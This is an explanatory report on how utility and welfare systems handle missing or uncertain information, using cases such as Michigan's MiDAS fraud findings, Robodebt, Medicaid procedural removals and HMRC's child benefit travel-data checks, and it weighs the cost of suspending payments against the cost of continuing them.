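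EDF says 1,000 watts is enough to run lights, a television and a coffee machine together, but not a washing machine, an oven or the heating system (The Connexion, *EDF France will not cut off customers who fail to pay*). Whether a home can stay warm under this limit depends on how it is heated. A gas boiler can keep running because it needs only a little electricity for its pump and controls. With 1,000 watts of direct electric heating, the poorly insulated house from the heat pump example would slowly cool until its rooms were only 2°C warmer than the air outside.

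This minimum supply costs the supplier little. A household that used all 1,000 watts for 60 days would consume 1,440 kilowatt-hours, which would cost €360 at an assumed 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most would use far less, since lights and a fridge draw only a fraction of the limit on average.

Marvin Schur's death shows how a limiter can fail. Schur was 93 and lived alone in Bay City, Michigan. He owed the city's electricity company about $1,000, and on 13 January 2009 a worker fitted a limiter to his meter. It tripped in the following days and cut off his power completely. Resetting it required going outside. Neighbours found Schur dead in the house on 17 January, and the pathologist concluded that he had died of hypothermia. The city manager did not know whether anyone had explained the device to Schur in person. A neighbour reported seeing money clipped to the utility bills on the kitchen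 table.

The limiter was meant to guarantee a minimum supply, but after a single overload it provided none, and only an elderly man in a freezing house could restore it. The case also weakens the argument that a visit is enough protection, because someone did go to the house. A visit helps only if the visitor has to speak to the customer and is allowed to leave the supply as it is.

British smart meters can limit power in a safer way, and a device that worked like them would have restored the power in Schur's house. Under the specification, a meter that cuts off the supply after an overload immediately lets the customer switch it back on. If nobody does, the meter restores the power itself after a set time, unless a prepayment customer has run out of credit outside the protected hours. It also turns off the setting that made it disconnect, so a second overload doesn't cut off the power until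 the supplier resets the limiter.

### Bans on cut-offs in dangerous weather

Heat can kill as well as cold. On 7 September 2018, Arizona Public Service cut off electricity to Stephanie Pullman, a 72-year-old who lived near Phoenix. She had paid $125 two days earlier and still owed about $51. The temperature reached 107°F (42°C) that day. She was later found dead at home, and the medical examiner listed heat exposure as a cause of death along with heart disease. Cutting off a customer over such a small debt makes commercial sense only if it costs the company almost nothing.

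Arizona's regulator responded in 2019 by stopping cut-offs from 1 June to 15 October. Other rules forbid disconnection when the forecast passes a certain temperature. Either kind of rule would have protected Pullman on the day she lost her supply.

A ban with fixed dates is easy to program and check, but it encourages companies to disconnect customers before it starts. EIA found that disconnections were most common in October, and The Philadelphia Inquirer links this peak to the bans that some states impose. A household that loses power in late October may enter the winter without it, and a rule that only forbids new disconnections won't restore it. EIA's figures can't show how often this happens, because they don't include how long each disconnection lasted.

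A temperature rule covers a heatwave in May or a freeze in April, which a calendar rule may miss. But it usually depends on the forecast for only the next day or two, so a company may disconnect a home on a mild Monday, and by Thursday the house may be dangerously cold. To prevent this, the rule would have to require reconnection when dangerous weather is forecast. That is easy for electricity with a remote switch, but reconnecting gas requires a visit.

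The program that applies the rule also needs a default for uncertain cases. If the weather service sends no forecast, the program should cut off nobody that day. Collecting a debt a day late costs very little, and a missing forecast may be a sign of a storm that would make a cut-off dangerous. Companies should also apply the rule to limiters, since Schur died while on a limiter, which officially left him connected.

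### Who pays when nobody is cut off?

Suppliers argue that if they cannot recover a debt, they have to raise other customers' prices. They also argue that disconnection stops a debt from growing, and that the threat of it persuades people who can pay to do so.

DirectorsTalk's *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation*, which carries an announcement by British Gas's owner, cites an industry estimate that household energy debt could exceed £7 billion by the end of 2026. That is about £250 for each of some 28 million homes. But suppliers will not lose the full amount, because many customers will eventually repay what they owe, and cutting off customers who have no money does not recover the debt.

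Arrears programmes try to recover some of the money while the supply stays on. In British Gas's "You Pay, We Pay" scheme, the company matches what a customer pays. An announcement says that more than 16,000 customers have received £12.7 million this way, or nearly £800 each on average. Matching a £400 payment costs the company little if it would not otherwise have received that payment, since it would probably have written off the matched £400 anyway, but it loses £400 if the customer would have paid in full. The announcement includes no comparison group, so it doesn't show which case is more common.

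The question is no easier to settle in the United States, because EIA declined to collect the data on the age of debts, defaults on payment plans and accounts written off that are needed to compare cut-offs with arrears programmes across the country. Until companies publish such figures, their argument about other customers' bills supports charging and pursuing the debtor, but is a weak reason to cut off the last thousand watts of supply.

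Companies also have to choose which overdue accounts to disconnect first. Some creditors rank debtors with risk scores, and a utility could do the same, but little seems to be public about how utilities choose. EIA's survey counts notices, disconnections and reconnections but does not cover how accounts are selected.

A score that predicts only how much money a cut-off will bring in could be dangerous even if it is accurate. The people who pay fastest after losing power may be those who need it most, such as a parent with a newborn or someone who keeps insulin in a refrigerator, and the score would put them near the top of the list for disconnection. A company that uses such a score should remove protected households before ranking the rest. If it doesn't know who lives in a home, it should send someone to find out before cutting off the supply.

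## What happens when a benefits system treats missing information as grounds to stop payment?

An electricity company disconnects a home over a debt it can measure, but a benefits office often acts because information is missing. The missing item may be an unreturned form, a wage record or, with British child benefit, a record of a parent's flight home. The program that runs the benefit still has to enter something in the file, and that entry decides whether the person gets paid.

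If an office asks a claimant for a payslip by the 15th and none is in the file on the 16th, the program could record "no answer yet" and keep paying, or record "failed to cooperate" and stop. Either entry is consistent with the missing payslip, but the second blames the claimant when the office doesn't know why it is missing.

| What the program finds | Some possible reasons | What it may record |
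|---|---|---|
| No reply by the deadline | The letter went to an old address, the claimant is in hospital, or the claimant has found a job | Non-cooperation |
| No matching record | The employer reports late, the claimant is self-employed, or the claimant did not work | Requirement not met |
| Two databases that disagree | One covers a different period or a different person, or the claimant hid income | Overpayment or fraud |

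Benefits offices have a sensible reason to stop paying at some point when claimants don't reply, because some of them have died, moved abroad or found work. A missing reply is evidence that someone is no longer entitled, but it can be weak evidence. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 claimants are still entitled, and that 10% of them fail to return a form, compared with 60% of the other 500. Of the 1,250 missing forms, 950 (76%) would belong to people the office should still be paying.

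### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search for fraud. The system compared claimants' reports with other records, such as the wages that employers reported. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court, claimants said that when the records disagreed, the system sent a questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if the person did not reply within ten days. They said the questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had no reason to check after finding a job.

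Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is hardly evidence of that. A claimant who had misread a question could get the same finding as one who had lied. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged it had imposed large fines automatically, without a human double-checking the computer's conclusions. The system also searched six years of old claims, some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, and few people keep payslips that long.

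Published error rates differ because they cover different cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and a 93% error rate from the state's initial review. InsuranceNewsNet applies the 93% only to findings that no human had reviewed. By the time of the 2017 settlement, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. These figures are consistent if the initial review covered about 22,000 findings made by the computer alone.

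The state auditor's 92% figure comes from appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could exaggerate the problem. But even if only 20,000 of the 50,000 findings were false, an accused claimant would have a 40% chance of being innocent, and the state expected the number of false findings to grow.

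The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused claimants proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. A claimant could therefore have a finding made against them for missing a questionnaire, and that finding could become final because they also missed the appeal deadline.

The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. Democrats in the state's House of Representatives said in a statement that accused families had missed rent payments, lost their homes to foreclosure or gone bankrupt (Michigan Building Trades). Compensation for such losses took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that they could recover money from the state (Michigan Public, 2022). The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

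Most of the accused got nothing from the settlement, which covered people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. According to the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused by computer, but the lawyers' list of those who qualified had only about 8,100 names. If everyone on the list claimed, they would get an average of about $2,500 each, before legal fees.

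Unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3%, and the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). Automated fraud detection must have looked like a way to recover overpayments without hiring many investigators.

The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, a later director of the agency, told Bridge Michigan that this "was baked into the system". The state had also tightened its eligibility laws two years before MiDAS started, so the software cannot account for the whole fall.

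Most claims under investigation still went unpaid after people were brought back into the process. A state audit found that in December 2022 the agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted pandemic benefits heavily, but the audit's figure doesn't show how many.

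### Australian software that went on applying an old law

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to late 2019, treated a mismatch between databases as a debt. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The average is A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Anyone who couldn't produce old payslips to correct this could end up with a debt they did not owe. A royal commission later called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

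Another Australian system was unlawfully cancelling payments while that commission was at work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines a largely automated system that penalises job seekers for missing compulsory tasks, such as appointments and job applications. Missing a task without a valid reason can result in a demerit point. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the tasks are within the person's abilities, the job seeker enters a "Penalty Zone". For further failures, they lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the payment cancelled. They must wait four weeks before they can get it back.

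Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment if a person had persistently missed tasks and did "not satisfy the Secretary" that they had a reasonable excuse. A person who gave no explanation was therefore in the same position as one who gave a bad explanation, so the rule failed closed when officials were in doubt.

In April 2022 parliament changed the duty to cancel payments into a choice, and required officials to consider the person's circumstances first. The software carried on cancelling without this step. By July 2024 it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, according to the Ombudsman's report. The department paused cancellations on 4 July, but another 45 people lost their payments afterwards because the pause did not cover cancellations under a separate section of the Act. It paused those on 24 September.

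The program failed silently while doing exactly what its designers had once asked of it. No database was offline and no document was missing. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem. A test that only compared the program with its original specification would also have missed it, because the mistake was in the specification.

The benefit pays between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight in ordinary cases, while one estimate cited by the Commonwealth Ombudsman puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978. A four-week wait costs someone who is probably already poor at least A$1,430. The framework's stated purpose is to encourage people to look for work and to reserve financial penalties for those who persistently fail to do so without a valid reason. A program cannot apply that distinction unless someone asks people for their reasons.

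The 2022 law also required the department to set up a framework of digital protections, but more than three years later it still had not done so, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). The agencies accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one to keep cancellations paused until the systems complied with the law.

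### How Americans lose health insurance over a form

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It had about 82.4 million members in 2025, according to *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from CMS, the federal agency that oversees it. State governments run Medicaid and regularly check whether each member still qualifies. A state first looks at the data it already has. If that isn't enough, it sends the member a form and allows at least 30 days for a reply. If the member doesn't return the form, the state can end their coverage for a "procedural" reason, without having found them ineligible.

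US states removed about 25 million people from Medicaid between spring 2023, when a pandemic-era ban on removals ended, and autumn 2024, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Roughly seven in ten of these removals were procedural, meaning that the state ended coverage without finding out whether the person was still entitled to it. Some of those people had found other insurance and ignored the form, but the data don't show how many were still entitled.

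Sometimes the state already had the information it needed. Children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents do, so a state's data may confirm that a child is eligible without confirming that a parent is. The rules required states to test each person separately, but some states' software tested the household as a whole and sent everyone a form. If the parent did not return it, the child lost coverage too. In September 2023 federal officials announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had this fault, and that nearly half a million people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

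Other errors involve wrong information. Tennessee merged a family's record with another family's while converting its files to a new system. The mother, whose surname was Davis, lost her coverage and later regained it. Pradhan and Liss report in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* that she testified she became pregnant before she could rebook her surgeries and then had a serious complication. A state official blamed a worker's typing error and the conversion rules, which the agency had designed with the consulting firm Deloitte. A lenient default for missing documents would not have protected the family, because the merged record looked complete.

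Deloitte has contracts worth at least $6 billion for eligibility systems in 25 states, according to Fortune (2024). A shared supplier may repeat a mistake in several states, though each state sets its own rules and supplies its own data. In Texas, system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people, KFF Health News reported, citing a federal audit.

The problems continued into 2026. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager whom Michigan refused benefits in 2025 even though she was eligible. According to KFF Health News, the attorney who helped her overturn the decision blamed an IT error in a Deloitte-run system. Correcting it took months, and several times she considered giving up.

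Lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project told KFF Health News that they can often get an eligible person's coverage back by writing to the state agency's top lawyer. Most Floridians do not know they can do this, so it mainly helps people who already have a lawyer.

### What states will do when they find no record of work

From 1 January 2027, a 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer. The usual minimum is 80 hours a month, though people can also qualify by earning enough or studying at least half-time. The requirement applies to nearly 20 million people, mostly adults who joined when states widened the programme. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out what a state must do when its data contain no sign that a person works.

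Suppose a self-employed cleaner works 90 hours a month and has no employer to report it. In a state that uses the quicker of two permitted procedures, a renewal would go like this:

1. The state searches the records it can reach, such as wage data and other benefit files, and finds nothing about the cleaner's work.
2. It sends a renewal form together with a "notice of noncompliance", which explains how to prove the hours or claim an exemption.
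3. The cleaner has 30 days from receiving the notice to reply, and stays insured during that time. The state assumes that the notice arrived five days after the date printed on it, unless the cleaner shows otherwise.
4. If the cleaner sends satisfactory proof, the state renews the coverage. If not, it must check whether the cleaner qualifies on some other basis, such as disability.
5. If there is no other basis, the state gives at least ten days' warning and ends the coverage. The cleaner can ask for a hearing or apply again.

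For a notice dated 1 March, the 30 days would end in early April, and coverage would have to end by 31 May. Until the deadline, the system holds its last state, so the cleaner stays insured and a new applicant with the same missing record stays uninsured. After the deadline, it fails closed and covers neither of them.

The slower procedure sends the form first and the notice only if the form doesn't settle the matter, which gives the member two periods of at least 30 days to respond. But in states that choose this procedure, a person with several gaps in the file can get less protection than a person with one. If the state also lacks proof of the cleaner's address, for example, and the cleaner doesn't return the form, the state can end the coverage without sending a notice of noncompliance.

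The word "noncompliance" in the notice's name is also misleading. CMS acknowledges that the notice works much like a request for information and doesn't mean the state has decided that anyone broke the rules. A cleaner who has worked 90 hours may take the word as a final decision and not reply.

The rule handles one kind of missing information much better. People whose health seriously limits their ability to work are exempt, and states must look for evidence of this in the past 12 months of medical claims. If there are no claims, the state must ask the person and may not treat the gap as proof that they are well, because claims arrive late and uninsured people often have none.

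States can take a person's word during the first year of the new Medicaid rules, but at least six will demand documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). An uninsured person who is too ill to work may be unable to afford the doctor's visit that would prove it. From 2028, no state will be able to accept a person's own statement of ill health more than once during a continuous period of coverage. CMS argues that asking for evidence later will encourage people to get treatment, which will create the records the state needs. This is plausible for people who already have coverage, but it doesn't help applicants who can't get coverage in the first place.

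Some states were not ready to make these checks. Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that in October Louisiana did not know how to verify school enrollment and Missouri had no automatic way to verify medical conditions. In both states, records would be missing mainly because the computer could not look them up.

More frequent checks cause more of these errors. Affected members will renew twice a year instead of once, and Indiana and New Hampshire have planned quarterly checks, according to NTD's *CMS Releases Medicaid Work Requirement Guidance for States*. If each check wrongly removed 3% of entitled members and nobody got back on in the meantime, two checks a year would remove about 6% and four would remove about 11%.

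On 13 November 2026, CMS let states adopt a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that use it must still assess everyone, but they won't refuse or remove otherwise eligible people solely for failing the work requirement. In effect, the work test fails open for six months. CMS also urged states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information.

States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay the Medicaid work requirement. By late November, about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reports that Connecticut and California are among those planning to delay. Nebraska has applied the requirement since May. The Democrats,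 who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse it.

A similar change to food assistance shows what could happen. The same 2025 law extended the programme's work requirement to more people, and participation fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulties in applying the new rules. The national figures don't separate people who no longer qualified from people who couldn't get through the process.

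Supporters of the Medicaid work requirement want to keep benefits from people who don't deserve them and to save $300 billion over ten years. CMS adds that work improves health and helps people become self-sufficient, and that states need records an auditor can check. These reasons support having a work requirement, but they don't justify removing someone who meets it. Removing that person saves as much as removing someone who doesn't meet it, so a state has little financial reason to find its mistakes.

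### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) traces six American state and county systems through public documents and argues that the decisive choice in a welfare system is who bears the cost of its errors. In Michigan, claimants paid for the agency's mistakes with their wages and savings. Los Angeles County has a programme, launched in 2021, that uses data from several agencies to predict who is at risk of becoming homeless and offers those people help. If a prediction is wrong, the government pays for help that somebody did not need.

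Dedyaev lists other features that kept the Los Angeles programme from becoming punitive. Its model cannot impose a penalty, and people exercise judgement before anything happens, so the model's output is not a decision. No law ties a person's rights to the model's score. Outside researchers evaluate the programme continuously.

The contrast is useful but imperfect. MiDAS searched for past fraud among people who already had a claim to money, while the Los Angeles model identifies people the county can offer extra help. The model can also miss someone who then becomes homeless. That person is harmed by the error but has no decision to appeal, because no existing benefit was taken away. Early signs suggest that the programme substantially reduces homelessness, but Dedyaev had no published results from the experiment designed to test this.

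The study also argues that welfare systems easily become more controlling and that reversing this is very costly. An agency can count the money it recovers within a budget year, but it cannot easily count the evictions it avoided by continuing to pay. New York's labour department publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. An agency that reports only such savings counts the harm of a false denial as zero.

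Michigan is the main evidence that automatic accusations are harder to reverse than to start. According to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision started them, while reversing them took nine years of litigation, a supreme court ruling and $20 million. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the state had spent about $47 million on the system, and the automatic findings ended in August 2015, less than two years after they began. It took nine years to compensate the people harmed.

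Six cases cannot show how common this drift is. Dedyaev chose each one to illustrate part of the theory and did all the coding alone, and conflicts leave more documents than quiet corrections do. Dedyaev also writes that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic, though it began in 2013, and uses this to argue that crises do not explain the drift. Some of the evidence points to general inertia instead. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, nine years of outside criticism changed none of the features that Dedyaev tracked in a child welfare tool. But in Washington state, lawmakers strengthened a supportive programme for young people leaving foster care twice in four years through ordinary legislation.

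The Medicaid reprieve will test the argument. In states that use it, the government will keep paying for a member's coverage when a work record is missing, but only until 30 June 2027. From the next day, a missing record can end that coverage. The law already requires this change, so it will take effect without any further decision, even in a state whose computers still cannot identify who is ill or in school.

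## What does it cost to keep paying while a claim is checked?

A benefits office that keeps paying while it looks for a missing record may never get the money back, but stopping payments leaves some entitled families short until the search ends. Offices seldom publish enough figures to compare these harms. Since 2024, though, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has run three versions of the same check. It stopped payments immediately in two of them and waited a month in the third.

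The check looked for parents who had emigrated and were still receiving child benefit. About 6.9 million families get this benefit, which in 2026–27 is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. A family that claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years if the family moves abroad without telling anyone.

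To find these families, HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, which is responsible for borders and immigration. The Home Office matched them with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, explains that most of these records come from details passengers give before they travel, so someone who cancels a trip can still appear to have left. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not show where anyone lived.

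### Three versions of the same check

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and started with 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. Experienced staff searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for the people the Home Office had flagged. Someone who still had a British job after supposedly leaving had probably not emigrated, so the staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This cleared 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

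HMRC eventually found 61% of those 3,656 claimants ineligible. The other 39%, or 1,411 families, had been entitled to the money all along. HMRC's other child benefit checks found about 50% of claimants ineligible, so it judged the pilot a success and took the higher rate as support for suspending payments immediately.

In August 2025 HMRC began the first full rollout. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the PAYE check was too difficult for their temporary replacements. So it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. By October it had suspended 23,794 claims.

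Two other changes made things worse. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent people an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office's search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search flagged some parents for time abroad before the child in question was born.

Many of the other mistakes came from gaps in the travel data. Some parents had flown out and come back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the data did not cover. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family that never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the records showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC's chief executive,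 Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90%) of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible.

The pilot did not reveal the Irish problem, probably because it was too small. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), an HMRC official estimated that the pilot had covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland.

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let other families confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

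The second rollout began in March 2026 with the employment check back at the start. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC no longer investigates people in Northern Ireland for travelling to Ireland. When a claim is in doubt, the system now fails open for a month, so payments continue while the claimant has time to reply. If the claimant has not replied by then, the system fails closed and payments stop. The claimant then has another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim.

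| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment check | Before the enquiry | After payments stopped | Before the enquiry |
| When payments stop | Immediately | Immediately | After a month without a reply |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| Found ineligible | 61% of enquiries | 39% of closed enquiries | Almost half of about 650 closed enquiries |

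HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and ended the claims. But this did little to protect families in the first rollout, because the procedure was to suspend first and nobody had trained the temporary staff to look at the record that would have cleared thousands of people. Once trained, the staff cleared those people within weeks.

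### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The pilot's 61% and the first rollout's 39% cover different groups, so the fall does not by itself show that the rollout was far less accurate. The pilot's figure leaves out people whom the employment check cleared before an enquiry began. The first rollout's figure includes such people because HMRC had already opened enquiries into them.

The National Audit Office calculated that 54% of the people investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the first rollout, when people cleared by PAYE checks are counted in both. When they are excluded from both, the pilot's rate is 61%. Excluding the 5,327 people cleared by the late PAYE check in the first rollout, about half of the remaining closed cases were ineligible, which is close to the second rollout's rate so far and to the usual rate for HMRC's child benefit checks. Moving the employment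 check therefore seems to explain about half of the apparent fall.

This split is approximate because HMRC could not fully separate the cases cleared by PAYE checks from those cleared by families' own evidence, according to a minister's answer in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*, 2026).

The standard of proof also changed. A parent who could confirm eligibility by phone during the first rollout might have failed to produce the right documents in the pilot. HMRC thinks this explains the lower rate. If so, either the first rollout let some ineligible people keep the benefit, or the pilot took it away from some eligible people who struggled with the paperwork. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, which is some evidence for the second explanation. HMRC first estimated that the pilot had prevented £17 million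 in incorrect payments (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025)), but the estimate is now £15 million.

The month-by-month figures in Marks's letter show another problem.

| | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 12,800 | 13,100 | 13,700 | 14,400 |
| Ineligible | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,600 | 9,300 |
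| Still open | 10,000 | 5,700 | 500 | 100 |

In December, only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible. Over the next two months HMRC closed another 9,500 cases and found about 90% of them ineligible. Many of these families had never replied. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that HMRC had "deemed" 5,600 claimants to have left the country because they had not responded to letters or phone calls. The 39% therefore partly reflects how many people did not answer.

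Failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, where the unemployment agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, because a family that has emigrated is unlikely to receive a letter sent to its old British address. But a family that has moved across town may not receive it either, and HMRC's figures do not show how many of the 9,300 families found ineligible replied. That number fell from about 9,600 between February and July as some families had their cases reconsidered. If 14% of the original findings were wrong, as in the pilot, about 1,300 families would have lost the benefit by mistake, and most of them would not have got it back by July. The true number may be smaller, because it was easier to prove eligibility in the first rollout.

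Early results from the second rollout may understate the proportion of families found ineligible, for the same reason the December figures for the first rollout did. Nearly 3,500 of the second rollout's 4,100 cases were still open in July. Families with proof tend to reply quickly, while the cases of families who don't reply take months to close, so the proportion found ineligible could rise well above half without the check becoming more accurate.

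HMRC's interim figures were also wrong. In January, Marks said that 17,048 claimants, or 71%, had got their payments back by the end of December (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). The corrected number is 12,800. HMRC had mistakenly counted cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

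Published counts of the eligible claimants whose benefit was suspended without warning also differ. The National Audit Office's press release says "over 8000", while Marks's letter gives 14,400. The full report lists 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries and another 5,327 whom the late PAYE check cleared. That total of 14,156 had grown to about 14,400 by July as HMRC settled more cases. The press release probably counts only the first group. Both groups lost their payments without warning, so the larger number is the better measure of how many families the first rollout wrongly cut off.

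### What a month's grace would have cost

HMRC spent £13.3 billion on child benefit in 2024–25. Dividing this by 6.9 million families and 12 months gives an average payment of about £160 a month. If HMRC had paid all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month, the cost would have been

£160 × 9,300 ≈ £1.5 million

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so a month's grace would have used up about 2.5% of the saving.

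This calculation assumes that the ineligible families received the average amount, that all of them would have kept collecting it for the full month, and that HMRC would have recovered none of it. The last two assumptions probably overstate the cost of waiting. The first could make the estimate too high or too low. If every ineligible family had three children, each would have received about £270 a month, and waiting would have cost £2.5 million, or 4% of the saving. Waiting three months at the average rate would have cost £4.5 million, or 7.5%.

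The £60 million is an estimate too. It works out at about £6,500 for each ineligible family, or 40 months of average payments, so it presumably includes money HMRC would have gone on paying for years. Even if the true saving were half as large, a month's grace would have cost only 5% of it.

Suspending payments immediately also withheld money from 14,400 eligible families. At the average rate, this came to £2.3 million a month, more than the £1.5 million a month that HMRC avoided paying to ineligible families. HMRC later paid the arrears, but the eligible families could not use the money for food or rent in the meantime. By the break-even rule, suspending payments immediately was the better choice only if wrongly suspending a family's payments did less than about two-thirds as much harm as wrongly paying a family for the same period.

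HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring payments, so it is unclear how long the families waited. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November, but it confirmed about 1,600 of the 14,400 families as eligible only after December. It had expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden", but it handled more than 22,500 phone calls from people affected by the rollout. By April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 claimants, averaging about £63 each.

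If a month's grace had spared all 14,400 eligible families a suspension, it would have cost taxpayers about £100 for each family spared. Some families would have missed the letter or replied late. But even if only half had replied in time, the cost would have been about £210 per family spared, which is still not much to pay to avoid wrongly stopping a parent's income.

The employment check is even cheaper. Putting it first would have spared about 5,300 families without HMRC paying any extra benefit, although experienced staff cost more than temporary ones. But PAYE doesn't cover self-employed parents, and parents who live on benefits have no wages for it to record. More than 8,800 eligible families in the first rollout were not cleared by the check, so the month to reply is the main protection for families like these.

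Waiting has some drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. A parent who has emigrated can use the month to assemble misleading documents, and HMRC has to keep each case open for longer. A well-known grace period could also make people slower to report a move, though a month's payment is a small reward for delaying. HMRC can reduce the incentive further by reclaiming the money, but debts are harder to collect from people who live abroad.

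HMRC has nevertheless adopted the grace period. It announced the change in November 2025, saying that a month's notice "strikes the right balance" (statement reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC*, 2025). In September 2026 Marks expected the whole programme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC was considering searching over a longer period, with safeguards against flagging parents for an absence before their claim. Those safeguards will need testing, because an unplanned extension of the search period caused false matches in the first rollout.

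### What happened when India checked fingerprints

HMRC's claimants had to prove only once where they lived, but in parts of India people have to prove who they are every time they collect wages or food. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran large randomised experiments on these checks in two states and got very different results.

The first was in Andhra Pradesh, where the state was introducing smartcards for a pension scheme and a public works scheme that guarantees rural households paid employment. Officials had previously paid people through post offices or local intermediaries, and some of the money never reached them. Under the new system, a bank's agent in the village checked each person's fingerprint against their card and handed over the cash.

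The state let the researchers randomise which of 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the cards early (112) and which received them later (45). The researchers surveyed households about two years after the rollout began, when the new system was handling only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts. They compared all the early subdistricts with all the late ones, so the results include villages where the cards had not yet arrived.

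*Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that people on the works scheme in the early subdistricts were paid six to ten days sooner and spent about 20 minutes less collecting the money. Leakage in the works scheme, the gap between what the government paid out and what people said they received, fell by about 41%. The researchers found no sign that the cards had made it harder to get work or pay. Around nine in ten users preferred the new system.

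Andhra Pradesh kept a manual override, so people who had no card, or whose fingerprints the machine could not read, could still be paid without the fingerprint check. This matters for manual labourers and older people, whose fingerprints are often worn. Leakage fell substantially even though a dishonest official could steal by pretending that a fingerprint had failed. The experiment therefore shows that a check can save a lot of money without being compulsory for everyone. It did not test the cards without an override, so it can't show how much the override helped to keep people in the scheme.

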